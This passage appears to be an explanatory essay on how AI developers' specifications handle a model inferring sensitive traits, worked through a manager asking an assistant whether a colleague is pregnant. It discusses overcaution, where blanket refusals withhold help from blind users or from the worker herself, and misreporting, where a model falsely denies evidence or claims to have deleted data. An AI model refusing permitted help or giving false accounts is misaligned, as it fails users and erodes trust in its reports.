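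Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values for Claude to weigh. In one passage, Anthropic does want Claude to infer a trait, the user's age. Claude should adjust its behaviour if there are signs that the user is a minor, but should avoid "unfounded assumptions" about age from inconclusive evidence.

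These documents describe aims. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's own admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Traits that a voice can and cannot show

OpenAI drew a different distinction in its system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could listen and speak. A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and safety tests. OpenAI defined "ungrounded inference" as a conclusion about a speaker that nobody could draw from the audio alone, such as their religion, intelligence or criminal history. It defined "sensitive trait attribution" as naming a trait the audio could plausibly show, such as an accent or nationality.

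OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, and to hedge when it named a trait that the audio could show. The model should decline to say how intelligent a speaker was, for example, but if asked about the accent, it could answer that the speaker sounded British. In OpenAI's test, an early version responded as OpenAI wanted to 60% of such requests and the released version to 84%. The score doesn't show how often the model was right about an accent, and because it combines refusals with answers, it doesn't show which of the two improved.

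This rule depends on how well the evidence supports the conclusion, which is not quite the same as depending on method, fact or use. Part of Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences also depends on the evidence. The rule protects speakers from baseless labels but does less for their privacy, because the model is freer to name a trait when it is more likely to be right.

The distinction also shifts as models improve. The card listed socioeconomic status among the things a voice cannot show, but in the HearSay tests two years later, one model was right about speakers' income more often than not. If that result holds for recordings other than public lectures, income may belong with accents among the traits a voice can show, and a model following the 2024 rule could start stating speakers' incomes once it can infer them accurately.

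OpenAI applied the idea to pictures in its 2025 system card for two later models, o3 and o4-mini. It tested whether they refused to identify people in images or make ungrounded inferences, such as judging someone's character from their looks. A test like this detects guesses made without any basis, but it would miss a correct inference, such as when the Priva-See app inferred a pregnancy from a calendar.

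### A manager asks whether a colleague is pregnant

Suppose the pregnant worker's manager pastes three months of her messages into an AI assistant and asks whether she is pregnant. In the messages, she mentions feeling sick, turns down wine at a client dinner and moves several meetings to fit appointments.

The manager breaks OpenAI's usage policies by asking, because he wants to infer a sensitive attribute without her authorisation. Under Google's policy, whether he may ask depends on whether the law requires her consent. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would weigh her privacy against his reasons for asking, and he has given none.

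The 2025 Spec gives the most guidance on how the assistant should answer. It prohibited the assistant from responding to requests for private information about people, but let it summarise or classify text the user supplied, because someone who already has the text gains little from a summary. One approved reply turned an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. However, the assistant was not allowed to "create or infer missing parts" of restricted content. It could arguably include the worker's due date in a summary if one of her messages gave it, but it could not say she was pregnant if the messages only hinted at it.

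The Spec thus treated inferring a fact as worse than repeating one, while most privacy rules do the reverse. This makes sense here because the manager can read a due date without help but may not have noticed what the hints together suggest.

The assistant should decline to guess whether a worker is pregnant, and could offer to help the manager plan cover for absences in the team. It should give the same answer whatever the messages contain, because refusing only when it sees signs of pregnancy would itself reveal information. Suppose managers ask about 1,000 workers, 50 of whom are pregnant, and the assistant refuses when it sees signs of pregnancy and otherwise replies that it sees none. If it sees signs for all 50 and for 95 of the others, a manager who gets a refusal can conclude that the worker has about a 34% chance of being pregnant, up from 5%. OpenAI had a similar reason for telling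 its models in 2025 to avoid confirming or denying that they had confidential instructions.

If the worker asks about herself, she has agreed to the inference, so the privacy objection no longer applies. The assistant can explain that her symptoms fit a pregnancy, among other causes, and suggest a test. The 2025 Spec took this approach with a user who felt dizzy on standing up. It approved a reply that named the most likely cause and recommended seeing a professional, and it treated a flat diagnosis as a violation.

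However, the manager could pretend to be her. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the model was to refuse to tailor political persuasion even to a user who asked for it, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Extending that rule to health would be a mistake, because a great many people ask about their own symptoms and few of them are managers posing as an employee. The assistant can still be wary when someone asks about "my" symptoms and pastes in three months of office chat.

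A doctor who asks about a patient has a better claim to the answer than the manager does. She may need to know before ordering an X-ray, and the patient gave her the information for the sake of treatment. Under contextual integrity, the inference is proper, though it would be improper for a company doctor who meant to pass the answer to the employer. The doctor can also find out more easily by asking the patient or ordering a test, so an assistant helps her most by reminding her of those options.

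In another version, the manager asks only for a summary of the project, and the assistant notices the signs of pregnancy itself. Nobody has done anything wrong yet. The summary should leave out the pregnancy, under the new Spec's principle against mentioning context merely because it is available. The assistant should also avoid hints, such as advising the manager to find someone else to lead the project from May.

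Finally, suppose the manager adds that he asked the worker and she wouldn't say. OpenAI's policy applies in the same way, because she had not authorised the inference before he asked either. But her refusal makes her wishes clear, and he now wants the assistant to get round it. Her refusal should stand even if he argues that she will tell everyone in a month anyway. In a passage about users that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec says the model should not treat its prediction of what someone may eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The same should apply to the worker, who may have her own reasons for waiting and could lose the pregnancy before then.

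### The costs of refusing

A model that refused to infer anything sensitive would sometimes be dangerous. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. A reply that only names a hardware shop violates the Spec because it ignores the risk of suicide. The user may only want to tie down furniture before moving out, but expressing concern needlessly does much less harm than missing a real risk.

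In medicine, a general warning can often replace an inference about the user. If a user asks about isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, the assistant can warn that anyone who might be pregnant should not take it. The leaflet in the packet gives every reader the same warning. A general warning is less useful when the right advice depends on the person, as it might for the dose of a painkiller.

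Refusals can also exclude people with disabilities. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an earlier model that could interpret images, described a trial with Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people. Some testers wanted it to describe the faces of people they met. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because face analysis can be biased and can help users identify strangers. But an assistant that won't mention that a colleague is visibly eight months pregnant withholds from a blind user what sighted people can already see.

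A model that is supposed to protect privacy may also lie to do so. If it protects the worker by falsely telling the manager that nothing in the messages bears on his question, the manager has less reason to trust its next answer. The model can stay honest by declining to guess about a colleague's health, without commenting on the evidence.

A blanket refusal would also stop people from protecting themselves. Suppose the worker shows the assistant an email and asks whether her colleagues could tell from it that she is pregnant. To help her, the assistant has to make the same inference it should refuse to make for her manager.

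### Forming, storing, acting and telling

A model can infer something about a person, store the inference, act on it or share it, and a rule that suits one of these steps may not suit the others.

Developers have the least control over whether a model forms an inference. A model that understands a message about an ultrasound has more or less inferred a pregnancy already, and training it not to mention the pregnancy doesn't undo the inference. A ban on noticing would be as impractical for a model as it was for Tim, who could hardly ignore his neighbour's truck. But a model can refuse to go looking for sensitive facts, for example if the manager asks it to search a thousand messages for signs of pregnancy.

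Storing a guess is easier to control than making one, and more often unnecessary. A stored guess may remain after it stops being true, so an assistant that has recorded a user as pregnant may suggest prams to her after a miscarriage. It may also bring the guess into unrelated tasks, such as an email to her employer. The new Spec's distinction between what a user said and what the model inferred matters most here, because an unlabelled guess soon looks like something she said. It would be sensible to go further and store sensitive guesses only if the user confirms them. OpenAI also expects the model not to claim that it has deleted or forgotten something without confirmation that it has.

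Acting on an inference can be considerate. An assistant that suspects a user is pregnant might suggest a cooked dish instead of sushi without mentioning the suspicion. Mowshowitz summarises the new Spec as telling the model to work in what it knows "silently or naturally" where possible. But silence can also hide an inference, as it did when Target printed adverts for lawn mowers beside those for nappies. Cornelißen says users who ask how the model used their context should get a full and accurate answer, but this helps only those who think to ask. When an inference changes the help someone gets, the model should usually mention it. In a good example from the 2025 Spec, a user on a video call gestures to a chainsaw and asks how to use it. The model says it will assume the user is new to chainsaws, so the user can correct it if it is wrong.

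A model can act on an inference about a user without stating it. In another of the 2025 examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep, warns that the decision might be impulsive and encourages the user to talk to someone, but doesn't call the user manic.

Telling a third party what was inferred is the hardest step to undo. A developer can delete a stored guess, and a user can ignore a bad restaurant suggestion, but a manager who is told that his colleague is pregnant can't unlearn it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec's value of care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, and the colleague is clearly one of them. But she isn't the assistant's user and will probably never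 learn that her manager asked.
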